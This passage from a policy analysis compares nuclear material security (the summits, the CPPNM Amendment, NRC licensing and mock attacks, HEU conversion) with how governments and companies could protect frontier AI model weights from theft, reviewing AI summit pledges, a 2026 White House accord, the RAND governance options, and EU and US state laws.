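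Ukraine is a stronger case. It had kept its HEU for years despite American requests, but in 2010 its president promised to remove it by the next summit. The last shipment left in March 2012, days before leaders met in Seoul. Japan promised in 2014 to send away more than 500 kilograms of weapons-usable material and announced at the 2016 summit that it had done so. In both cases the government had a deadline because it would face other leaders at the next summit. American money and technical help were also essential.

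Belarus shows how easily such a bargain could fail. In December 2010 it agreed to give up its HEU by the Seoul summit and expected an invitation in return. It suspended the deal in 2011 after the United States sanctioned it for its treatment of the opposition. In 2016 Malin and Roth still counted Belarus among the hardest cases.

Sources disagree on how many countries gave up all their weapons-usable material. Malin and Roth call Argentina the eighteenth to do so since the summit process began, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts eight. The smaller number covers only countries that took part in the summits, which probably explains much of the gap. Neither number shows how many countries would have given up their material without the summits.

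The 2005 Amendment to the CPPNM obliges countries to protect civilian nuclear material at home. About 35 countries had joined when the first summit met. Reuters' *Tightened global nuclear security measure takes effect in May* (2016) reports that Nicaragua and Uruguay became the 101st and 102nd in the spring of 2016, enough to bring the Amendment into force. By April 2025, 137 countries had joined.

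| Period | New parties | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 to April 2010 | about 35 | 7 |
| April 2010 to April 2016 | about 67 | 11 |
| April 2016 to April 2025 | 35 | 4 |

Ratification sped up during the summits and slowed afterwards, which would fit with the summits having helped. But countries that began changing their laws in 2005 might have finished in those years anyway, and by 2016 fewer countries were left to join. Leaders in Seoul had also aimed to bring the Amendment into force by 2014, but it took until 2016. The summits probably sped up ratification without being its main cause.

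The summits did much less about the largest stocks. Malin and Roth estimate that military organisations controlled about four-fifths of the world's HEU and plutonium. Most of the concrete pledges did not cover this material. Participants also failed to agree, even in principle, to stop the growth of separated plutonium stocks.

### After the last summit

Russia, which had broken off most nuclear security cooperation with the United States over Ukraine, did not attend the 2016 summit. With Russia absent and Pakistan outside the most important joint pledge, the summits had lost influence over two of the countries whose nuclear security mattered most.

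The leaders left the work to five international bodies, including the IAEA and Interpol, each with an action plan. In *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Matthew Bunn of Harvard found that the plans added little to what those bodies were already doing. Participants also set up a contact group of senior officials to meet once a year alongside the IAEA's general conference. The group kept specialists' attention on the subject, but officials lack the authority to overrule a finance ministry.

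Ten years later, the nuclear security expert Sitara Noor wrote in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that leaders' interest had declined considerably and that the IAEA's nuclear security work still depended on voluntary contributions, which made its funding uncertain. She writes that interest is hard to keep up because when nuclear security works, nothing happens, and politicians see little reason to spend more on it. The same will be true of model weights if companies protect them well.

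### AI summits and the Seoul commitments

Governments have held four large AI summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government published a list of good practices for AI companies that included securing model weights. The declaration countries signed there did not mention weights.

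Companies, rather than governments, made the clearest pledge, at the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. They promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The wording came from commitments that American companies had made at the White House in 2023. Zhipu AI signed in Seoul, and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later, so American and Chinese developers have already made the same promise on weights.

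The promise to invest sets no security level, date or test, so a company could claim to have kept it by buying one new firewall. The signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and outsiders can check whether they did. METR's 2025 list of companies with published frameworks contains twelve of the twenty signatories and no other companies. Some of the twelve published after the deadline.

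A company can have a written framework and still guard its weights poorly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept the 2023 promises. The average score for protecting weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero does not prove that a company has no defences, since it may have good reasons to keep them secret, but it means the public cannot tell whether most of these companies kept their promises.

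The Paris and New Delhi summits focused more on investment and wider access to AI. Neither produced a new pledge on weights, so the companies were never asked at a later summit to report on their Seoul pledge. Leaders at the Nuclear Security Summits knew they would meet again in two years and have to say what they had done, an advantage the AI summits lost when their focus changed.

### The White House accord of 2026

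On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four points. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check this monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work. The points cover models that hack into other systems, but not people who steal the models. All six companies had made the Seoul promise on weights two years earlier, so the new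 accord commits them to less on theft than they had already agreed to.

The accord could still become useful for protecting model weights. It includes outside audits, which the nuclear summits never required, and an auditor already inside a company could also test its weight security. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and could add weight security to them. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company could choose ones that suited it.

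According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign the accord. Both companies run data centres that serve other developers' models to customers, so an accord that covered theft of model weights would need their signatures too.

### What the US-China talks produced

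The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments made the dialogue permanent and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both, except that the Chinese text uses "AI" where the American one uses "Super Intelligence". Both governments planned the next exchange for November.

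Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, set out his expectations on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he mentioned exchanging methods for testing models before release, keeping humans in charge of the technology, and the incident channel. He did not mention the security of weights. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the channel or which incidents they would report.

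Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the Chinese account, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer communication about safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. None of these accounts mentions an agreement on protecting weights or any plan to discuss it.

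The meeting was a poor time to discuss a subject so close to espionage. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes Bessent as saying that American companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

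### Would summits on weight security work?

The nuclear summits worked best when a government controlled the material and could finish a visible task by the next meeting. Once uranium has left a country, inspectors can confirm that the storage site is empty. A leader who announced that a company had deleted its spare copies of a model could not prove it in the same way.

A summit on weights could be much smaller, because few countries have companies that train leading models or data centres that run them. But the nuclear guest lists suggest that a small group needs a clear rule for admission. Organisers could invite any country that trains or hosts closed models above an agreed level of danger, and admit others when they qualify. Gulf countries that host American models might then attend before some larger countries.

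A leader can't give away a private company's weights, but can bring measures that a government has already taken.

| What the leader announces | Who must act first | What other countries can check |
|---|---|---|
| A law that requires SL3 protection for the most dangerous models | Parliament | The law and the regulator's budget |
| Mock attacks on every company covered by the law | Government testers and the companies | Dates, number of tests and, in general terms, the results |
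| Background checks for company staff who handle weights | Security agencies | How many people they check and how long it takes |
| A pilot data centre designed for SL5 | Government and builders | That it exists, but little about how secure it is |
| The same protection for government copies as for company ones | Ministries and armed forces | Very little |

The first three are the most promising because a leader can direct officials or propose a law, and the results leave a public record. The law would be the most valuable, since the others can lapse with a change of government. It is also the hardest for an American president to promise, because Congress has to pass it. The need for congressional action also delayed the CPPNM Amendment, which the United States, host of the first summit, did not ratify until 2015.

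Leaders of countries that host data centres could also jointly pledge not to accept the weights of the most dangerous models unless the data centre had passed an independent test. As with a gift basket, a few willing countries could start, and companies would have a reason to choose their data centres. A country that stayed out could attract business by being cheaper, so the pledge would also need support from the developers' home governments.

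Similar summits on AI model weights would probably speed up laws and testing that governments already half intended. Like a convention, they would do little against theft by states. Russia's absence in 2016 suggests that either the United States or China could walk out over an unrelated dispute, such as the current one over chip restrictions. Allied countries could continue without China, but the pledges would then not cover Chinese companies' closed models.

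Two years between meetings would also be too long for AI. It might be better for leaders to meet briefly every year, perhaps alongside a summit they already attend, with each leader first reporting on last year's pledge. Malin and Roth similarly suggested that leaders meet on nuclear security alongside the G20 every four years.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December 2026. Before then, each could name the office that will answer the incident channel and tell it to report any theft of dangerous weights by criminals. They could announce this without revealing how their companies protect their models or needing a company's permission. The office would still depend on companies to tell it about a theft.

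## Private firms as holders of the thing to be protected

Private companies can be held to nuclear security rules. They run American nuclear plants, two of which process highly enriched uranium (HEU), and a regulator approves the plants' security plans, stages mock armed attacks on them and can shut them down. Governments control bomb material while private companies hold the leading AI models, but private ownership does not in itself prevent similar regulation. The larger problem is that AI developers need no licence, and most of the new AI laws require a company to describe its security without setting a standard for it.

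### Private companies with nuclear material

Congress allowed companies to own reactors from 1954, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Since then, companies with a licence have been able to own enriched uranium and plutonium. Possessing either without a licence is a crime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licences for civilian sites and enforces their terms.

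The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, names two private plants licensed to process Category I quantities: BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee. Both must be able to stop theft as well as sabotage. Power plants have to prepare only for sabotage, because their fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb.

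The two fuel plants are the closest counterpart to a company that holds dangerous model weights, but they are unusual because they mainly make fuel for the US Navy's reactors, and the government can cover their security costs in the price it pays. The power plants are better evidence that ordinary commercial companies can operate under strict security rules. There is less evidence that a company can protect something thieves want while also selling it to the public.

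### Licences, inspections and mock attacks

A company that wants to run a power reactor must submit a security plan covering its guards, barriers, alarms, computer defences and response to an attack. Once the NRC approves the plan, the company has to follow it. At least ten armed responders must be available at all times.

Before employees can enter the protected part of a power plant unescorted, the company checks their identity, past jobs, credit history and reputation, and arranges a psychological assessment. The FBI checks their fingerprints against criminal records. Supervisors then watch for worrying changes in behaviour, and staff face random drug and alcohol tests. These rules do not require American citizenship. At the two fuel plants, people with access to the HEU also need a federal background investigation, much like the one for a security clearance.

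Nuclear power companies with decades of experience in guarding buildings are still learning to protect their computers. The NRC carried out 162 security inspections in 2025 and found 64 problems, all but two in the lowest categories of seriousness. Of the 61 at power plants, 41 were in cybersecurity, which the NRC has inspected under its current programme only since 2022.

Inspectors found 48 per cent fewer problems than in 2024. Security may have improved, but the inspectors also checked less. In June 2025 the NRC told them to check only the minimum sample its procedures require, and a government shutdown then stopped routine inspections for six weeks.

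Each site faces a mock armed attack every three years. Inspectors first walk around the site and rehearse attacks on a tabletop model to find weak points. They then write the scenarios with help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command. At a power plant, the attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. At a fuel plant, they may also try to steal uranium. Electronic equipment replaces live weapons, and a second guard force protects the site during the exercise.

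The guards defended the site effectively in 30 of the 33 exercises completed in 2025. In another, the attackers "destroyed" part of the plant's vital equipment before the guards stopped them and saved the rest. The defence was ineffective in the remaining two. From 2018 to 2025, the defence was ineffective in eight exercises, with no more than two in any year. The NRC rated all eight as findings of very low significance, which seems lenient for failures in what it calls the most realistic test short of a real attack.

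Guards would probably do worse in a real attack than in a mock one. A plant has to arrange a second guard force for the exercise, so it knows when the mock attackers are coming. The choice of attackers has also raised doubts. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply them, although Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants.

Scheduled tests can also miss everyday failures. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty. A former security manager had already warned the NRC. The NRC passed the complaint to the plant's owner, which found no evidence for it. The NRC acted only after a television station obtained the video, and later fined the owner $65,000.

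The NRC is now giving companies a larger part in the tests. After the round of inspections that ends in 2028, it plans to watch a single exercise that the company conducts itself. This will save money, but Y-12 shows the risk of relying on an operator's view of its own security.

An AI regulator could copy most of this system and test companies more often, since mock digital attacks are easier to stage than physical ones. It could also report its results as the NRC does. The NRC publishes the number and seriousness of the problems it finds, but sends Congress the details in a separate, non-public document because they would help an attacker.

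The NRC's sanctions would be harder to copy. The agency can fine a company or order changes, but its strongest power is to suspend or revoke the licence a plant needs to operate, and no American regulator has that power over an AI developer.

### Who pays, and where the company's duty ends

The company pays for its own guards, fences and computers. It also helps pay for the regulator, because Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from fees. The yearly fee for a power reactor is more than $5 million. In many states, the company can pass these costs on to customers through electricity prices that a public commission approves.

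A leading AI developer could easily afford fees on that scale. A regulator with a budget of $50 million and ten licensees would charge each of them $5 million a year, much less than the cost of training a leading model. The security itself would cost far more. AI companies have no guaranteed prices, so a company that spends more than its rivals on security has to raise its prices or accept lower profits.

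A company does not have to defend against attacks by an enemy state. This exemption goes back to a dispute over the Turkey Point reactors in Florida, in which an opponent argued that the plant should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) covers any enemy, "whether a foreign government or other person". A federal court upheld the rule the following year, and NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats it for the newer licensing procedure.

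The words "or other person" leave the boundary unclear, because a terrorist group might also count as an enemy of the United States. In practice the NRC sets it at what it can reasonably expect a private guard force to defeat.

The government and power companies share responsibility for protecting reactors from aircraft attacks. The government is responsible for stopping a hijacked airliner. In case the government fails, NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* requires companies to assess what a large airliner would do to a new reactor and to include practical design features that would keep the core cool after a crash.

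That arrangement would suit model weights better than a complete exemption for attacks by states. A company can't be expected to defeat a foreign intelligence agency, but it can limit outgoing data, keep few copies and store keys in hardware, so that a successful break-in yields less. The government could supply warnings, vetting and counter-intelligence. The amended CPPNM similarly gives the state overall responsibility for protecting nuclear material, while the licence holder carries out most of the protection.

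### What RAND learned from other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares how the United States gets companies in several industries to adopt security standards. The text refers to seven sets of rules, but the table lists eight, covering nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and two groups of government contractors. A later table omits the cloud rules, which may explain the difference.

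They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of them worked for an AI developer at the time, and some officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration had just taken office.

Mitch and colleagues conclude that four elements are essential, the first being a body with enough legal authority, money and skilled staff. The electricity industry had voluntary reliability standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them until Congress made penalties possible in 2005. The office that enforces the health privacy rules at one point had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations.

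The second is a clear set of requirements. Exact instructions are easier to follow and enforce, while general goals let a company choose measures that suit its site. Either kind can become outdated. For example, the government went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

Third, an outsider has to check that the company meets the requirements. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found some without basic protections such as multi-factor login. The department now requires outside assessments for many contracts.

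The last element is a penalty for failure, such as a fine, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity. Regulators use penalties sparingly and usually give a company time to correct the problem first.

The study could not establish which set of rules produced the best security, because companies publish too little about how well they are protected. The four elements are therefore lessons about getting companies to comply, and a company that complies with weak rules can still be easy to steal from.

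Mitch and colleagues then describe four options for AI. Under the first, Congress would give a regulator power over every developer of high-risk models, including the power to inspect, run mock attacks and halt training. Under the second, only companies that sell AI to federal agencies would have to meet the standards. The third is a voluntary certificate issued by an industry body. Under the fourth, companies would regulate themselves, with government help on standards, threat warnings, testing and staff vetting.

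| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Standards for federal suppliers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certificate | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the judgements of the researchers, who say the choice of option should depend on how dangerous policymakers think the models are.

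The rating for mandatory standards seems generous. According to the study, they would defend against states, but their strictest requirements are meant to reach only RAND's SL3 and SL4, which don't cover top-priority operations by the most capable states. The scheme for federal suppliers would require SL5 for models that handle secret data, but it gets a lower rating because a company can avoid it by not selling to the government.

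The mandatory scheme would also sort models by training computation, which is a poor guide to danger as methods improve. The lowest class covers every model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations, so a student who trained a tiny model might have to register it. The researchers call the thresholds illustrative, and a real law would need an exemption for harmless models.

Fines in the scheme start at $100,000 for late reports and similar faults. For the worst failures they start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, capped at a fixed share of the company's revenue, perhaps 2 per cent. Only the power to halt training would come close to the NRC's power over a licence.

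Even the voluntary option could be useful. One person in the industry complained that the government shares too much technical data that companies can get elsewhere, and too little analysis that would help executives decide how much to spend. Government testers can also imitate a patient state attacker better than most private firms can. Private tests typically last two or three months, whereas a federal team spent eight months testing the defences of one government agency. But such teams are short of staff, and the agency that ran that test lost some of its testers in early 2025.

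### How AI companies differ from nuclear operators

The most important difference is licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve a company's security plan before the company can receive its first kilogram of highly enriched uranium, whereas an AI developer can rent or buy chips and start training without anyone's permission. By the time a regulator hears of the model, the weights may have been on a poorly protected network for months. A law could require a licence before a large training run starts, but neither the American federal government nor the European Union has adopted such a law.

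Nuclear operators also compete with each other much less than AI developers do. A power station sells electricity, which is the same whoever makes it, and its owner gains little if another plant finishes its security upgrade late. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, because another accident anywhere could have shut down every plant.

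An AI company that releases a better model a few months before its rivals can take their customers. Mitch and colleagues warn that developers may see security as a cost that slows them down, and may hold back on it because they expect their rivals to do the same. A common standard helps because a company loses less by spending on security when its rivals do too. AI companies do have one reason for caution that power companies lack, since a rival might profit from their stolen work.

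Staffing is another difference, because many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens and American security clearances are generally open only to citizens. But the rules for nuclear power plants suggest that a clearance isn't always necessary. A government could check an applicant for links to foreign intelligence and tell the company only whether the person had passed. The chemical industry had a narrower check against a terrorist watchlist, and it identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to chemical plants.

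Mitch and colleagues discuss a similar check for AI staff. The check would need new legal powers, and the agency that vets people for clearances already has a backlog. The records may also be wrong or out of date, so a rejected applicant would need a way to appeal.

A nuclear plant has one licensee responsible for everything on the site, but protecting a single AI model may involve several companies. Anthropic's models, for example, run in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google. The developer controls who may use the model, while the cloud company controls the building, the servers and the staff who repair them, so each could blame the other after a theft.

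A law could make the developer responsible for every copy of its model weights, wherever it is stored. The developer would then have to choose its cloud companies carefully and write security requirements into their contracts. But a small developer has little power to inspect Amazon's data centres, so the regulator would need to inspect them directly. One inspection could cover every developer that uses the building.

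### What the new laws require

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most general duty. It requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

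A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how a company can meet this duty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

Under the code, each company states which attackers its security should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. A draft from March 2025 required at least RAND's SL3, but the final text doesn't specify a level.

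The code is more specific about protective measures. A company must keep a register, similar to a nuclear plant's stock list, of every device and place where it stores the weights. It must also encrypt the weights, prevent copying to unmanaged devices, restrict entry to the data centres, screen staff with access and have outsiders test its defences. It can use a different measure if that achieves the same aim.

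The code's security chapter also does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, so a model can become exempt as public models improve.

California requires much less. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks.

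The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists ten subjects that this framework must cover, including how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law therefore covers insiders as well as hackers, but does not specify how strong the protection must be. The company must update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

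The company must also follow its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague, because a promise to stop foreign spies is much easier to violate than a promise to take "appropriate measures."

The office of Senator Wiener, the law's author, says it puts existing voluntary commitments into law to establish "a level playing field". The law sets equal requirements only for publication, so a company that promises SL2 and one that promises SL4 can both comply.

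California's rule on reporting thefts is weak too. A company must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a criminal group copied a model but had not yet used it, the company could legally say nothing, although a warning would be most useful then. The European code is better because it requires a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

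New York has followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a developer to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if there was evidence that the theft increased the risk of serious harm, even if no one had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version closer to California's. This version keeps the 72-hour deadline for the incidents it covers, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

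Of these fines, only the European one is large for a leading developer. Of the four elements in the RAND study, the state laws include penalties but lack a common security standard and inspections that test the defences. The European rules come closer because the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models, though it has no equivalent of the NRC's mock attacks.

### How company commitments compare

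Some developers have promised more than California requires. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. It listed more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to the weights. According to Mitch and colleagues, Google also tightened security in 2025, when it found that a Gemini model was close to being able to help users carry out damaging cyberattacks.

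Anthropic's standard was meant to stop criminals and most insiders, so it was roughly comparable to SL3 and to the minimum in the European code. It did not cover states that specifically target the company. Earlier that month, Anthropic had revised its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders. The change may have been an honest description of what the company could achieve, but it also shows that a company can change its own rules without outside permission. A nuclear operator that couldn't meet part of its security plan would have to ask the NRC for permission to change it.

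Companies' commitments are also hard to compare. Mitch and colleagues found that three companies' frameworks together drew on six standards and guides, and that companies disagreed on when a model needs extra protection. A shared standard would help even without new penalties, because customers and insurers could see which companies met it. The White House accord does not yet provide one for weights.

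### The case against heavy rules

Opponents of strict rules argue that companies already have strong reasons to protect their models. They have spent a great deal on them and do not want a rival to get the weights for free. They also employ some of the world's best engineers. A government regulator might know less about AI security than the companies it regulates, and company staff who work through its checklist might stop thinking about real attackers.

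Arnold (2025), a political scientist, takes the opposite view in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He compares leading AI developers to private nuclear facilities and argues that commercial companies can't defend themselves against a determined state. He would leave low-risk models unregulated, but for the most dangerous ones he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances and weights treated as state secrets. He would present the cost as a joint investment by government and industry.

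The government could reasonably share the cost of defending weights against foreign states, since a nuclear operator's duty to protect its plant does not extend to attacks by foreign states. Taxpayers have less reason to pay for defences against ordinary criminals, which any company with valuable property needs. Treating weights as state secrets would also exclude many of the foreign researchers who build the models. Background checks without security clearances, as used at nuclear power plants, would exclude fewer of them.

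Cost is a more serious problem for small companies. Many defence contractors with fewer than 50 employees say that security rules make it hard to compete for government work, and some have given up on it. A large company can spread the cost of a security team over thousands of customers, so strict rules could leave the market to a few large firms.

California avoids this by exempting smaller companies from its main duties. But a model's value to a thief doesn't depend on its owner's revenue. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that this may require another law. It would be better to base the duty on how dangerous the model is, and to use public money to help small developers meet it.

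The strongest argument against heavy rules is foreign competition. If security slows American developers while Chinese ones work without similar limits, the United States could lose its lead. But it could also lose its lead through theft. To use invented numbers, suppose an American company is six months ahead and has a 30 per cent chance of having its weights stolen this year, which would wipe out the lead. Strict security cuts the chance to 10 per cent but delays the company's work.

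| Security | Lead if nobody steals the weights | Chance of no theft | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 6 months | 70% | 4.2 months |
| Strict, with a delay of 1 month | 5 months | 90% | 4.5 months |
| Strict, with a delay of 2 months | 4 months | 90% | 3.6 months |

Strict security helps the company stay ahead only if the delay it causes is shorter than about 40 days; a longer delay hurts the company. The result also depends on how much the rules reduce the chance of theft by the rival state. SL3 would reduce it only a little, so the case for SL3 has to depend on the harm that criminals and terrorists could do. SL4 and SL5 would do more against the rival, but they also cause the longest delays.

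This calculation includes only the lead over a rival. A government also has to consider the people who would be hurt if criminals used a stolen model. Those people benefit from better security even when it reduces the company's lead.

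## Scarce inputs, independent production and open release

Terrorists can't make uranium or plutonium themselves, so guarding these materials keeps them from building a nuclear bomb. Guarding one company's model weights achieves less, because other companies train similar models and some publish the weights. In 2026 the best published models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If a group can wait for a comparable model to be published, preventing theft delays it by only a few months, although that may be enough time to fix some of the weaknesses a model could exploit.

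### Why terrorists can't make their own material

Uranium isn't rare, and more than a dozen countries mine it. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is scarce because producing it takes a large industrial plant. About 5,000 simple centrifuges have to run for a year to make enough for one bomb, and the owner has to keep the plant supplied and hidden throughout. Producing plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant where workers handle the fuel by remote control. Several states have produced HEU or plutonium, but no terrorist group has come close.

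If thieves could not steal nuclear material anywhere in the world and no state gave it away, a non-state group could not build a nuclear bomb, however much money or expertise it had.

A leading AI model is scarce for a similar reason. Anyone can buy some chips and collect some text, but few organisations can assemble thousands of advanced chips and a team that knows how to use them. A terrorist group couldn't train such a model either. Open release weakens the comparison more than the lack of a rare material does, because some companies let anyone download their weights, while no state offers its HEU to the public.

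### Getting rid of highly enriched uranium

States have also tried to reduce the use of HEU so that there is less of it to steal. Its main civilian use is in research reactors, which supply neutrons for experiments and make medical isotopes. From the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union provided these reactors to dozens of countries, and many stood on university campuses with few guards.

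In 1978 the United States began converting research reactors from highly enriched uranium (HEU) to uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, which is impractical for a bomb. A reactor's core stays the same size and needs roughly as much uranium-235 as before, so if enrichment falls from 93 to 19.75 per cent, the fuel must hold about 4.7 times as much uranium per cubic centimetre. This required engineers to develop denser fuels. One that American regulators approved in 1988 holds up to 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, so it can replace HEU fuel that held about 1 gram. A research reactor near Munich uses HEU fuel with 3 grams and would need about 14 grams after conversion, which requires a new metal fuel that is not yet in regular use.

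The country that supplied the HEU usually takes it back. In August 2002, for example, 48 kilograms of HEU went by air to Russia from the Vinča institute near Belgrade, whose reactor had stood idle since 1984. Yugoslavia wanted help with its corroding spent fuel in return. The US government had no authority to pay for that, so NTI contributed $5 million. Such a shipment only moves the risk until the receiving country dilutes the uranium, which reduces the risk permanently and without the need for guards.

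AI developers have begun to reduce their models' dangerous abilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Like a converted reactor, such a model can still do its ordinary work but is less useful to an attacker.

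This change is easier to undo than a reactor conversion. Someone who steals low-enriched fuel would still have to enrich it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites tests in which a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to remove a model's refusals. An ability the developer left out of training is harder to add, because the attacker has to supply the missing data. A developer can also delete versions it no longer needs, such as early copies that don't yet refuse anything, which leaves fewer files to steal.

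### Other routes to a similar model

A group that can't steal a model's weights may still get similar abilities in other ways.

| Route | What it takes | Can a criminal or terrorist group use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model independently | Thousands of chips and a research team | No |
| Distillation | Many customer accounts and a model to retrain | In part |
| Stealing research ideas | Access to researchers, then chips to use the ideas | No |
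| Downloading an open model | A server | Yes |

Only the last route gives a small group a complete, powerful model. The other three matter mainly because a company that uses them may publish the result.

Independently training a model of a given capability takes less and less computation. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this index and took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148 and took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many. Both estimates are rough, especially the one for GPT-5. Uranium enrichment has also become more efficient since the 1940s, but much more slowly.

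In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a large number of questions, for example about programming, discards the poor answers, and trains its own model to produce the good ones. A limit on outgoing data can't prevent this, because a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, come to 4 gigabytes, or one five-hundredth of a 2-terabyte weights file. The company also can't block all answers, because it sells them. It can close accounts that send suspicious questions, but the developer can open others under new names.

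Someone who copies a model by training another on its answers can capture only what those answers contain, and still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from. If the original model refuses to write attack code, training on its answers won't teach another model to write it.

Stolen research ideas reduce the computation a rival needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods improve efficiency roughly threefold each year, so a developer whose methods are a year out of date could steal the latest ones and reach the same result with about a third of the computation. Someone who steals a nuclear bomb design still has to obtain the uranium.

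A spy can learn a research idea from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors and define five security levels for ideas, using the same five grades of attacker as the levels for weights. The experts they consulted considered spying through people highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. The main defence is to divide the work so that few employees know a whole method. At the top two levels, a company would also restrict its researchers' travel and communication, which would interfere with research more than securing a file does.

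A company can choose a high security level for its weights and a lower one for its ideas. This makes sense if criminals are the main concern, because they could use a finished model immediately but couldn't do much with a training method. This approach offers less protection against a rival state with its own developers and data centres.

### How far open models trail

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. On average, the open model was four months behind. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average gap would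 be six months.

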